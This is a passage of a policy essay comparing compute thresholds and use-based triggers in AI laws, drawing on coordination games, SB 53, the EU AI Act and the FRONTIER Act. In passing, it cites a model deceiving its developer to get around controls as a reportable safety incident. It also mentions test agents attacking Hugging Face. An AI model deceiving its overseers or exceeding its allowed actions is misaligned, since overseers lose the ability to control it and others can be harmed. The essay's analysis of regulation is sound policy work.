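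Doubt about whether the rival considers itself covered lowers q, and so does doubt about whether a rival who does will comply. Suppose a rival who considers itself exempt will skip. If the firm thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival considers itself covered, and a 50% chance that such a rival will comply, q is 0.3 and the firm skips. If the rule is so clear that both firms are certain to read it the same way, q rises to 0.5 and the firm complies, even though it still sees only a 50% chance that a covered rival will comply.

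Unclear wording also weakens the penalty. A firm that thinks the law has only a 50% chance of covering it expects a penalty of 0.75 instead of 1.5. It would then need to be about 56% confident that its rival will cooperate.

A compute threshold reduces these doubts for firms well above it, because a company training with ten times the threshold amount knows that it is covered. But it may not know whether a rival close to the threshold is covered, because outside estimates of training compute are rough. A public register of covered developers would remove that doubt.

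Context triggers can be clear too. If a law names software that ranks job applicants, companies selling such software can be fairly sure it covers them and their competitors, whatever models they use. This advantage is largest in a market where some firms use very large models and others use small ones. It disappears if the law's wording lets each firm argue that its product is an exception.

A rule on use may also require more firms to trust each other. Suppose a safe firm earns 4 only if all its rivals are safe, and each rival complies with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that all comply is 81% with two rivals but about 73% with three, which is below the 75% a firm needs without a penalty. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the requirement to 37.5%, which allows up to nine rivals. The example exaggerates the problem for many markets, where one careless competitor would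 do less damage.

### How small doubts select an outcome

A theory that allows for both everyone taking safety precautions and everyone skipping them can explain either result after the fact. Posner makes this complaint in *Richard McAdams’ The Expressive Powers of Law* about game-theoretic work on social norms, which he thinks seemed able "to explain too much". He writes that game theory is better at showing that cooperation is consistent with rational behaviour than at showing that rational people must cooperate.

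The theory of global games narrows the predictions by assuming that players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme developed it in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In the two-firm example, suppose each firm has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of x, the amount either would earn by skipping, minus any penalty. Before seeing its estimate, a firm has no strong view of x.

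1. If x is above 4, skipping is better whatever the rival does. If x is below 0, safety is.
2. A firm whose estimate is just below 4 thinks that its rival's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower. The rival may well be above 4 and certain to skip, so this firm skips too.
3. A firm with a slightly lower estimate can now predict that firms just below 4 will skip, and the reasoning continues downwards. In the same way, safety spreads upwards from 0.
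4. The two chains of reasoning meet at an estimate of 2. A firm at that point thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or to skip, so safety earns it 0.5 × 4 = 2, exactly what it would earn by skipping.

Firms therefore skip if they estimate x above 2 and are safe if they estimate it below 2. Without a law, x is 3, so they skip. With a penalty of 1.5, x is 1.5, so they are safe. Risk dominance gave the same outcomes, and Carlsson and van Damme proved that the two methods agree in two-player games of this kind when the estimation errors are very small.

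A penalty looks more powerful under this result than in the simple example, because a penalty well below 3 can remove the bad outcome. The result also shows why private reassurance may achieve little. A firm may know that safety would be its better choice if its rival were safe, yet still skip it because it is unsure how the rival sees the situation.

A public announcement works differently because each firm knows that its rivals have heard it. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed people who want both to judge a situation correctly and to match each other's actions. If a public signal and a private one are equally accurate, and people care equally about being right and about matching, they give the public signal two-thirds of the weight, although accuracy alone would justify only half.

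This helps a law that announces a clear rule, but it makes a poor rule more harmful. Firms may give a published compute threshold more weight than its accuracy as a guide to danger justifies, because they expect others to rely on it. A developer just below the threshold might then regard its model as safe enough. Precise public information can also bring back the problem of two equilibria. If all firms know the payoffs almost exactly from the same public source, they lose the private doubts that ruled out one of the equilibria.

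### Certain and uncertain thresholds

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a different kind of threshold in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten players could contribute money to prevent a disaster that would cost all of them. Some groups knew they needed 150 contributions in total, while others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200. Groups that knew the threshold usually contributed enough, but contributions collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made much less difference.

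A known threshold makes the situation a coordination game, but enough uncertainty about the threshold turns it back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the disaster would cost each player €15 and a contribution costs €1. When a group with a known threshold is one contribution short, a player who adds it saves €15 for €1. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere across a range of 100 contributions, one more contribution lowers the chance of disaster by only about 1 percentage point, which saves the contributor about €0.15 on average for the same €1.

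The threshold in the experiment was the amount of joint effort needed to prevent a disaster, while a compute threshold determines who has to obey a law. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a numerical trigger would work better than one based on use. Nobody knows how much safety work would prevent an AI catastrophe, and setting a legal line at 10^26 operations doesn't change that, so AI firms probably resemble the groups with an uncertain threshold. For them, a rule that clarifies expectations may also need penalties.

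### Whether a FLOP figure can be a focal point

*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, an essay on how ideas about AI policy spread, argues that a compute threshold is a poor focal point because people can always ask why it is set at one number and not another. Each group that repeats the proposal can change the figure, so support may split among different versions. A slogan such as "shut it all down" has no figure to change. According to the essay, a particular number could eventually become focal, but a policy built on it is not a focal point until then.

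This objection is stronger before a law passes than afterwards. Campaigners have to agree on a number, and firms and legislators will push for different ones. Once a statute contains a number, firms can coordinate on it even if the choice was arbitrary, just as drivers can all keep to the right even though the left would work equally well. Powers of ten also stand out from other figures, and legislators who copy an existing threshold make it more prominent.

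Conflicting interests could still weaken coordination around a threshold. McAdams and Nadler expect small differences in payoffs to matter little. In their example, a player accepts $99 for matching on the obvious answer rather than risk getting nothing by trying for $100. But *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, published the same year by Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich, suggests otherwise. According to its subtitle, tiny differences in payoffs can cause large-scale coordination failures. If two competing thresholds each favour a different group of developers, neither may become the obvious choice until a law with effective penalties settles the matter.

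## Whether the laws in force give firms stable expectations

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes laws by when officials settle their content. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court settles the content when it judges a particular driver. A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance, but a standard is harder to use, because each firm has to predict what a court will decide, often with a lawyer's help.

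Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper therefore depends largely on how often firms need to know what the law requires. Suppose a legislature would spend $2 million writing a precise rule or $200,000 writing a standard, and each firm would spend $5,000 applying the rule or $50,000 on advice about the standard. The rule saves each firm $45,000, so the savings cover the extra $1.8 million in drafting costs once 40 firms need an answer.

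On this reasoning, a precise rule should be most valuable in hiring, where thousands of employers face the same question, and least valuable at the frontier, with perhaps a dozen developers. Legislators have often done the opposite. The frontier laws start from a compute threshold, while Colorado's 2024 act covered software that was a "substantial factor" in a decision. One likely reason is that a compute threshold is unusually easy to write, since a state can copy it from another jurisdiction's law, although someone must later keep revising it as training methods change.

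### Three states with the same numbers

California, New York and Illinois share two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says President Biden's executive order inspired the compute threshold. The threshold has outlasted that order.

The laws reach any developer whose models people can use in one of these states, according to an analysis of the Illinois act on the legal site Mondaq. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earned $2 billion last year is therefore a large frontier developer in all three states, and it can expect a competitor of the same size to be one too.

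OpenAI has planned on this basis. It endorsed the Illinois bill, and on the day the state's House passed it, OpenAI released a voluntary Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the three laws. It said the states were beginning to create "a de facto national framework". The analysis on Mondaq similarly advises companies to run one compliance programme built around the shortest deadlines. This works because many duties differ only in degree. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's ordinary 15-day limit.

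OpenAI's framework is good evidence that a leading developer considers the states' duties settled enough to build on. It is weaker evidence about the thresholds, because OpenAI's revenue is so far above $500 million that the company would count as large under any revenue figure the states considered. The behaviour of a company with $450 million in revenue would be more informative.

### The EU's threshold and the federal bills

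The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can compare its training run with both numbers, so the difference doesn't make either law less predictable. But it gives many developers special duties only in Europe. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that about 50 models will fall between the two thresholds at the end of 2026. A company that trains one of those models for European customers can't assume that an American competitor with no European customers is doing the same tests.

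A federal law could change the American thresholds. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and came close to the states' definition of a large developer, but excluded any frontier developer with $50 million or less in revenue. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

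*Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that seven weeks later they introduced the core of the frontier provisions as a separate bill. It went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but its tests of company size are new. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs. Licensed outside organisations would assess companies in a higher tier, which requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in costs.

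These tests would classify some companies differently from the states' laws. The start-up in the earlier example, with $50 million in yearly revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending, would avoid California's heavier duties but count as large under the bill after little more than a year of such revenue. The retailer would face California's heavier duties but not count as large under the bill, because its AI spending of $200 million a year comes to $600 million over three years.

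Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal published in June, also differs on compute. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have enough revenue from AI or spend enough on AI research.

| Law or proposal | Status | Compute threshold | Test of company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Enacted | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, for heavier duties |
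| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25, as a presumption | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue for any duties, and a test close to the states' for heavier ones |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee when introduced | 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI costs over 36 months, for heavier duties |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research, for any duties |

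American legislators agree much more on the compute threshold than on company size. The sponsors of the federal bill kept the compute threshold but rewrote the company size requirement within two months.

### The quarrel over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, the press reported that Anthropic had shown congressional offices its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would override some state laws and let a federal judge halt a dangerous model at the Commerce Department's request. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

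David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the draft for treating models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, about a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

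Sacks has a strong case against a compute threshold of 10^25 alone, since Kumar and Manning expect more than a hundred models to exceed it by the end of 2027. His case is much weaker against Anthropic's framework, which would exempt a start-up with $40 million in revenue and a small research budget however cheap training became. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft bill a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the draft kept the framework's conditions on revenue and research spending, most of the companies Sacks worries about would have no duties under it.

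Other critics wanted a stronger bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they objected mainly to the override of state laws and to how hard it would be to stop a dangerous model, and that Anthropic promised revisions.

Anthropic's position on compute has also changed. When it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Within a year, it proposed a threshold one-tenth as high. Anthropic also says in its framework that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Other firms have reason to doubt that California's threshold will last when a company that supported the law now proposes a lower one.

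### Who can change a threshold

In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to block it and can extend that period by another three. Developers therefore get some warning of a change, but the AI Act sets no timetable for changes.

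California's threshold is harder to change. The California Department of Technology must advise each year on the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can act on that advice. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the removal of that power among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

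Even so, California's definitions are not settled. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices the state still has to make. The department must also align its advice with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that suits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25, the department would have to consider recommending the same one.

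President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before wider release, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). The order has no compute threshold and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers. The director could respond quickly to a small but dangerous model, but a developer can't work out in advance whether the order will apply to its model. This uncertainty matters less while the scheme is voluntary.

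The FRONTIER Act would let an under secretary of commerce raise its compute and money thresholds but never lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, publish each decision with reasons, and give 180 days' notice of any increase. A developer below the compute threshold would know that only Congress could bring it under the act.

But the bill also requires the official to set the thresholds to cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official would have no power to lower it.

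### Stability or accuracy

A fixed compute threshold is easy to plan around but becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. Updating it often can keep it accurate, but a developer might then start a training run under one threshold and finish it under another.

Lawmakers could ease this conflict by announcing changes in advance. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations for 2027 and fixes the figures for the next two years. If lawmakers wanted the threshold to keep pace with the largest training runs, which have grown about fourfold a year, they would choose 4 × 10^26 for 2028 and 1.6 × 10^27 for 2029. If they wanted it to track a fixed level of capability, and assumed that the compute needed to reach that level falls by two-thirds each year, they would choose 3.3 × 10^25 and then 1.1 × 10^25.

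Under either schedule, a developer would know which threshold applies in the year it plans to train. But by 2029 the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 144, so legislators would still have to decide what the threshold is meant to track. They could also get the rate wrong. If the compute needed for the chosen capability fell by a factor of five each year, it would be 4 × 10^24 by 2029, and the scheduled threshold would be nearly three times too high.

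Fixing the dates of reviews, as the FRONTIER Act does, is more cautious than fixing the numbers. A legislature could also limit how far one review may move the threshold. If the limit were a factor of three, a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations would know that the next review could not lower a threshold of 10^26 far enough to cover the run. The threshold would still lag behind a sudden advance, but frequent reviews would limit the lag. Neither kind of schedule helps much with replacing compute with a different measure, the other change that Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to make.

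Firms will also accept more discretion when they trust the officials who have it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the rulemaking power "very strong" in the FRONTIER Act and "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's draft. He thinks this makes the draft weaker, but accepts that limiting such powers could make sense for someone who expects a president to abuse them.

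In June 2026, the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* cites the suspension to argue that governments and developers may both face uncertainty without a clear statute. Even if Anthropic had known exactly how every state threshold applied to it, it might not have foreseen the suspension.

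### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 is one of the few context-based AI laws that have been in use for several years. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, after two postponements. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, must publish a summary of the results, and must notify candidates who live in the city.

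Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit results and notices, much as a job applicant might. They found audit results from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

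Suppose one employer bases its decision 30% on a software score, 40% on an interview and 30% on work experience. The score carries less weight than the interview and overrules nothing, so the employer has no duty to publish an audit. A second employer relies on the score alone and ignores the law, and a third uses no software. An applicant who visits their websites finds no audit on any of them. Only the employers know how they reach their decisions, and the law doesn't make the first employer explain why it is exempt.

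The same silence makes it hard for employers to know what to expect from each other. A company that pays for an audit can't tell whether its competitors are exempt or are saving money by breaking the law. It may also worry that publishing a bad result will invite a discrimination claim, a risk its competitors avoid by publishing nothing.

The state comptroller's audit in December 2025 showed that enforcement was part of the problem. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The definition therefore doesn't explain all the silence. But the auditors could describe their cases only as potential violations, which suggests that outsiders struggle to apply the definition even when they look carefully.

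A small change to employers' duties could make the law much easier to check without changing its trigger. If every employer that used screening software had to publish a short statement linking to its audit or explaining why it was exempt, an employer that published nothing would either be using no such software or breaking the law. The EU already requires something similar of providers, who must document why a listed system is not high-risk.

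### Delays in the EU and Colorado

The AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline. It delayed the duties for the listed uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for products by 12 months, to August 2, 2028.

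The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025 because preparations were behind schedule. European standards bodies had not finished the technical specifications that firms could follow to show compliance, and some member states had not appointed the authorities to enforce the duties. The Commission's guidance was also late. In Kaplow's terms, the Act's high-risk duties contain many standards, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The technical specifications were supposed to turn these into something closer to rules, but the specifications took longer to write than legislators had allowed.

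The Commission first suggested that the duties start after a decision that this support was ready, with the two later dates as final limits. Legislators chose the fixed dates, which are easier to plan around. Still, a software firm that had prepared for August 2026 gained little over a competitor that had waited, and both may take the next deadline less seriously.

Governor Polis signed Colorado's 2024 act with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed the act and then replaced it before any of its duties applied, so an employer that had begun preparing the yearly impact assessment had spent money on a duty that no longer exists.

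The AI Act allows a closer comparison between the two designs because it uses both. Its duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which rely on the compute threshold, began on time in August 2025, while its high-risk duties were delayed. Both sets of duties come from the same statute and the same Commission, so the age of the law or the choice of legislature can't explain the difference in timing.

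The trigger is probably not the main explanation for the delay either. The code of practice for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, more than two months late, even though a few large developers could help write it. The high-risk duties apply to far more firms, in fields as different as policing and education, and several of them depend on their own technical specifications. A context-based law with one simple duty, such as telling applicants about a hiring tool, might have started on time, while a law that required every frontier developer to meet detailed technical specifications might not have.

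The American laws are harder to compare. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and New York and Illinois have not yet started to apply their frontier laws. The weaknesses of Local Law 144 have had more than three years to emerge, under an agency that enforced it poorly. New York also replaced its spending threshold with a revenue threshold before its frontier law took effect, so a numerical trigger did not protect developers from the kind of revision that employers faced in Colorado.

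The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that compute thresholds make it easier for firms to tell whether they are covered. A developer that trains a model with well over 10^26 operations can tell that it is covered without asking how a court will read the law, while an employer in New York City has to interpret both Local Law 144 and its own hiring process. This advantage should remain even if Local Law 144 is better enforced, though clearer definitions could reduce it. Whether a threshold also lets developers predict their duties several years ahead depends on Congress and the state legislatures, which have been changing the terms every few months.

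## How each design sorts firms that differ in size and role

A firm may know exactly which duties it has and still have more or fewer of them than its activities warrant. Six invented firms, all doing business in California and the EU, show how differently the designs sort the same industry:

- **Large laboratory:** earns $10 billion a year, spends $8 billion a year on AI research and sells models trained with 5 × 10^26 operations.
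- **New laboratory:** has 200 employees and no revenue, and spends $2 billion a year on AI research. It has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and so far uses it only inside the company.
- **Biology company:** has 30 employees. It trained a model on protein and gene sequences with 3 × 10^24 operations and lets anyone download it.
- **Fine-tuner:** takes another developer's open-weight model, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and adds 10^24 operations of its own to make a customer-service assistant.
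- **Hospital:** uses a tool it bought to rank emergency patients by urgency.
- **Retailer:** has $50 billion in sales, trains only small programs that forecast demand, and ranks job applicants with software it bought.

The table shows the firms' positions in December 2026. The research-spending test uses the $1 billion figure that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, which is not law anywhere. The EU's high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

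| Firm | SB 53 | $1 billion research test | EU general-purpose model rules | EU high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Yes, all duties | Yes | Yes, including systemic-risk duties | Only for listed uses |
| New laboratory | Yes, lighter duties | Yes | Mostly after release in the EU | No |
| Biology company | No | No | Probably not (unsettled) | No |
| Fine-tuner | Probably not (unsettled) | No | Probably not (unsettled) | No |
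| Hospital | No | No | No | Yes, unless the tool predates the rules |
| Retailer | No | No | No | Yes, for its hiring software |

The first three columns clearly cover only the two laboratories. The last clearly covers only the hospital and the retailer, which train nothing large.

### The new laboratory and the biology company

SB 53 covers the new laboratory but requires little of it for now. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model. In AGORA's copy of the statute, deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. The new laboratory hasn't given outsiders any access, so it doesn't have to publish a report. It also doesn't have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, because only large frontier developers must do that.

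It still may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Most of the EU's duties also apply only once a model is released. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU, for example as a download or inside a chatbot. Internal use counts only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A laboratory that uses its model only for its own research probably meets neither condition. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, though, it must notify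 the Commission before release that the model exceeds 10^25 operations.

The research-spending test covers the new laboratory fully from the start. The laboratory is the clearest case in the table for Ball and Ramakrishnan's design, because agents in a developer's own test carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A legislature would still have to write duties that apply before release.

The biology company is the more troubling case, because none of the four columns clearly covers it. SB 53 is partly about biological weapons, but the company's model used only about a thirtieth of the law's compute threshold. Lowering the threshold might not help, because SB 53 applies only to foundation models. These must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks, and a model of protein sequences may meet none of these criteria.

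The EU's general-purpose rules have a much lower compute threshold. Under the Commission's indicative test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The company's model used 30 times that compute, but it generates amino-acid sequences. The guidelines count computer code as text, so somebody could argue that these strings of letters are text too. Even then, the model would have to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The guidelines exclude models that only play chess or predict the weather, even at 10^24 operations, and a narrow biology model looks more like those than like a chatbot.

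If the model falls outside the general-purpose class, the Commission can't designate it as posing systemic risk either, because that power extends only to general-purpose models. President Biden's order would have covered the company, since it set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Crossing that threshold doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because compute is a poor guide to what specialised biological tools can do. To close the gap, a legislature would probably do better to require tests of such models for particular abilities.

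### When adapting a model brings a developer's duties

Lawfare's doubt about whether SB 53 requires a fine-tuner to count the original training compute arises from two definitions that support different answers. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, which suggests that only the fine-tuner's own 10^24 operations count. But a frontier model's total includes the original run, which would bring it to 1.21 × 10^26. The first reading seems better because the definition of a developer refers to what that person used, though no court has settled the question.

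The EU has a more explicit test. The European Commission considers a firm the provider of a model it has modified only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. For the fine-tuner, that threshold would be 4 × 10^25 operations, 40 times what it used.

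The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of additional data takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, a firm could change a small model completely without becoming its provider, but might become the provider of a very large model by adjusting it lightly. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the relative threshold at present.

If the original model has systemic risk and a firm adapting it can't find out or estimate its compute, the firm's threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Suppose another firm uses 5 × 10^24 operations to adapt the same model. If it knows the original figure, its compute falls well short of a third of that figure. If the developer keeps the figure secret and the firm can't estimate it, the same work makes the firm a provider with systemic-risk duties.

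The original developer normally remains the provider when a customer builds its model into a product for the EU. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, the guidelines treat the firm that brings the model to the EU as the provider. A firm that fine-tuned the model, adding less than 1% to its training compute, could then have to assess the systemic risks of a model it did not originally train.

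A compute ratio can also miss a dangerous change that takes little computation. A firm that removed a model's safeguards this way could fall far below the one-third line and still alter the risk. The Commission could still regard that firm as a provider, because the ratio is only an indication that a change is significant. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The table's answer for the fine-tuner is therefore less certain than the ratio alone would suggest.

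If a firm becomes a provider, the Commission requires it to document only its modification and the new training data. This is sensible, since the firm may know little about how the original developer trained the model.

### The hospital, the retailer and everyone who hires

The hospital's triage tool could be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients, and the tool may also count as a medical device that needs an outside safety check. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the high-risk rules apply directly to medical devices, while the EU relies mainly on separate legislation for cars and aircraft.

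The delayed duties start eight months earlier for Annex III uses than for products, so a tool that fits both descriptions could have its first duties in December 2027.

A hospital that already has its AI tool may never have the high-risk duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Two hospitals could therefore use equally good tools on the same kind of patient, but the legal safeguards would apply only at the one that bought a newer design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate transitional rule, so the outcome may differ for a public hospital. The exemption spares hospitals from replacing equipment that works, but it isn't based on the danger to patients.

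The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that delayed these duties, also narrowed the product route. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), software used only for convenience or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component of a product. A system whose failure would endanger health still counts, so the change should not help the maker of a triage tool.

The retailer has the most revenue of the six firms, but none of the four designs covers a firm for its revenue alone. The EU covers the retailer because its software ranks job applicants. If the retailer also used AI to decide who may have a store credit card, that system would be high-risk too, but the retailer's demand forecasts would not be.

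Any of the other firms would join the retailer in the last column if it bought the same hiring software. The biology company has no clear duties as the developer of a model that might help with pathogens, but it would have clear duties as an employer if it used that software to hire. The two laws address different harms, so a legislature can't judge how well it has covered dangerous developers by counting the firms that have some duty under an AI law.

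### Relief for small firms and open models

SB 53 gives smaller developers fewer duties, while the EU mostly applies the same duties for high-risk systems to firms of all sizes but makes them cheaper for small firms to meet. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) have fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. The Digital Omnibus extended several of their privileges to small mid-caps, which the Commission defines as firms larger than SMEs with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets.

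Orrick reports that SMEs and small mid-caps can both use a simplified form of technical documentation, which the outside bodies that check products must accept. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says small mid-caps now also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which firms try out systems under supervision. Previously, a company lost this support as soon as it outgrew SME status. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* also lists lighter quality-management requirements and capped fines.

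The AI Act's maximum fine for a banned practice is normally €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for an SME it is whichever is lower. An SME with €40 million in turnover would therefore face a maximum fine of €2.8 million instead of €35 million.

The size limits depend on staff and turnover. With 200 employees and no revenue, the new laboratory would count as an SME despite spending $2 billion a year, unless a large investor's staff and turnover had to be added to its own. If it sold a high-risk system, it could claim relief meant for firms that struggle to pay for compliance.

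Developers of open models get a partial exemption that doesn't depend on size. As the European Commission explains, they need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for firms that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters, describe its architecture and use, and offer it free of charge under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it.

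The Commission reasons that a model anyone can inspect is already fairly transparent. Publishing the parameters reveals little about the training data, so the two duties concerning data still apply. The exemption does not apply at all to models with systemic risk. A company that released an open language model at 3 × 10^24 operations could use it, but the developer of the fine-tuner's original model, at 1.2 × 10^26, could not. This limit is reasonable because openness does not reduce the harm a dangerous model can do and makes the model impossible to recall.

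Few of these measures help small deployers. The AI Act has no general exemption for them from the high-risk duties, and Colorado's new act dropped its predecessor's exemption for employers with fewer than 50 staff.

### When an exemption is worth its cost

Louis Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2019) analyses exemptions for small firms. The basic case for them is that some compliance costs are the same for every firm, while the harm that regulation prevents often grows with output, so below a certain size compliance costs more than the harm it prevents.

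Suppose a law on hiring software costs each employer $20,000 a year and prevents $50 of harm, on average, for every applicant the software ranks. The break-even point is:

$20,000 ÷ $50 = 400 applicants a year

On this reasoning, a shop that ranks 60 applicants should be exempt and a retailer that ranks 100,000 should not. The number of employees is only a rough substitute for the number of applicants. A recruitment agency with ten staff might rank 30,000 people for its clients. Regulating it would prevent $1.5 million of harm, but it would qualify for an exemption for employers with fewer than 50 staff.

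The same calculation supports the EU's preference for cheaper compliance. If a simplified form cut the cost to $5,000, the break-even point would fall to 100 applicants, and the law could protect people who apply to much smaller employers.

When the potential harm is catastrophic, a developer's size does not by itself affect whether testing is worthwhile. Suppose testing a biology model costs $500,000 a year and might help prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 billion. Testing is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by at least 1 in 20,000, whether the developer has 30 employees or 30,000. Size would matter only if small developers' models were less likely to cause such harm. The legislators who passed SB 53 made roughly that assumption for the present but acknowledged that it might change.

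Kaplow also considers how firms respond to an exemption. Exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, both because they are unregulated and because they draw business from regulated competitors. Some firms may shrink to qualify. In his model, higher compliance costs don't always justify a wider exemption. The simple break-even calculation therefore overstates the case for exempting a small firm whenever customers can easily switch to it.

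### Which firms a policy should target

Kaplow treats each firm's harm separately, but one firm's safety can also depend on what it expects other firms to do. József Sákovics and Jakub Steiner model this kind of problem in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (2012). Participants with different costs and benefits decide whether to invest in a joint project that succeeds only if enough of them invest. A planner wants to make success likely while spending as little as possible on subsidies.

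The best participants to pay are those that contribute a lot to the project's success but gain little from it. A participant that gains a lot will invest even if it is only moderately confident in the others. One that gains little holds back until success is almost certain, and the others, knowing this, become more cautious too. Paying the reluctant participant therefore makes everyone else more confident.

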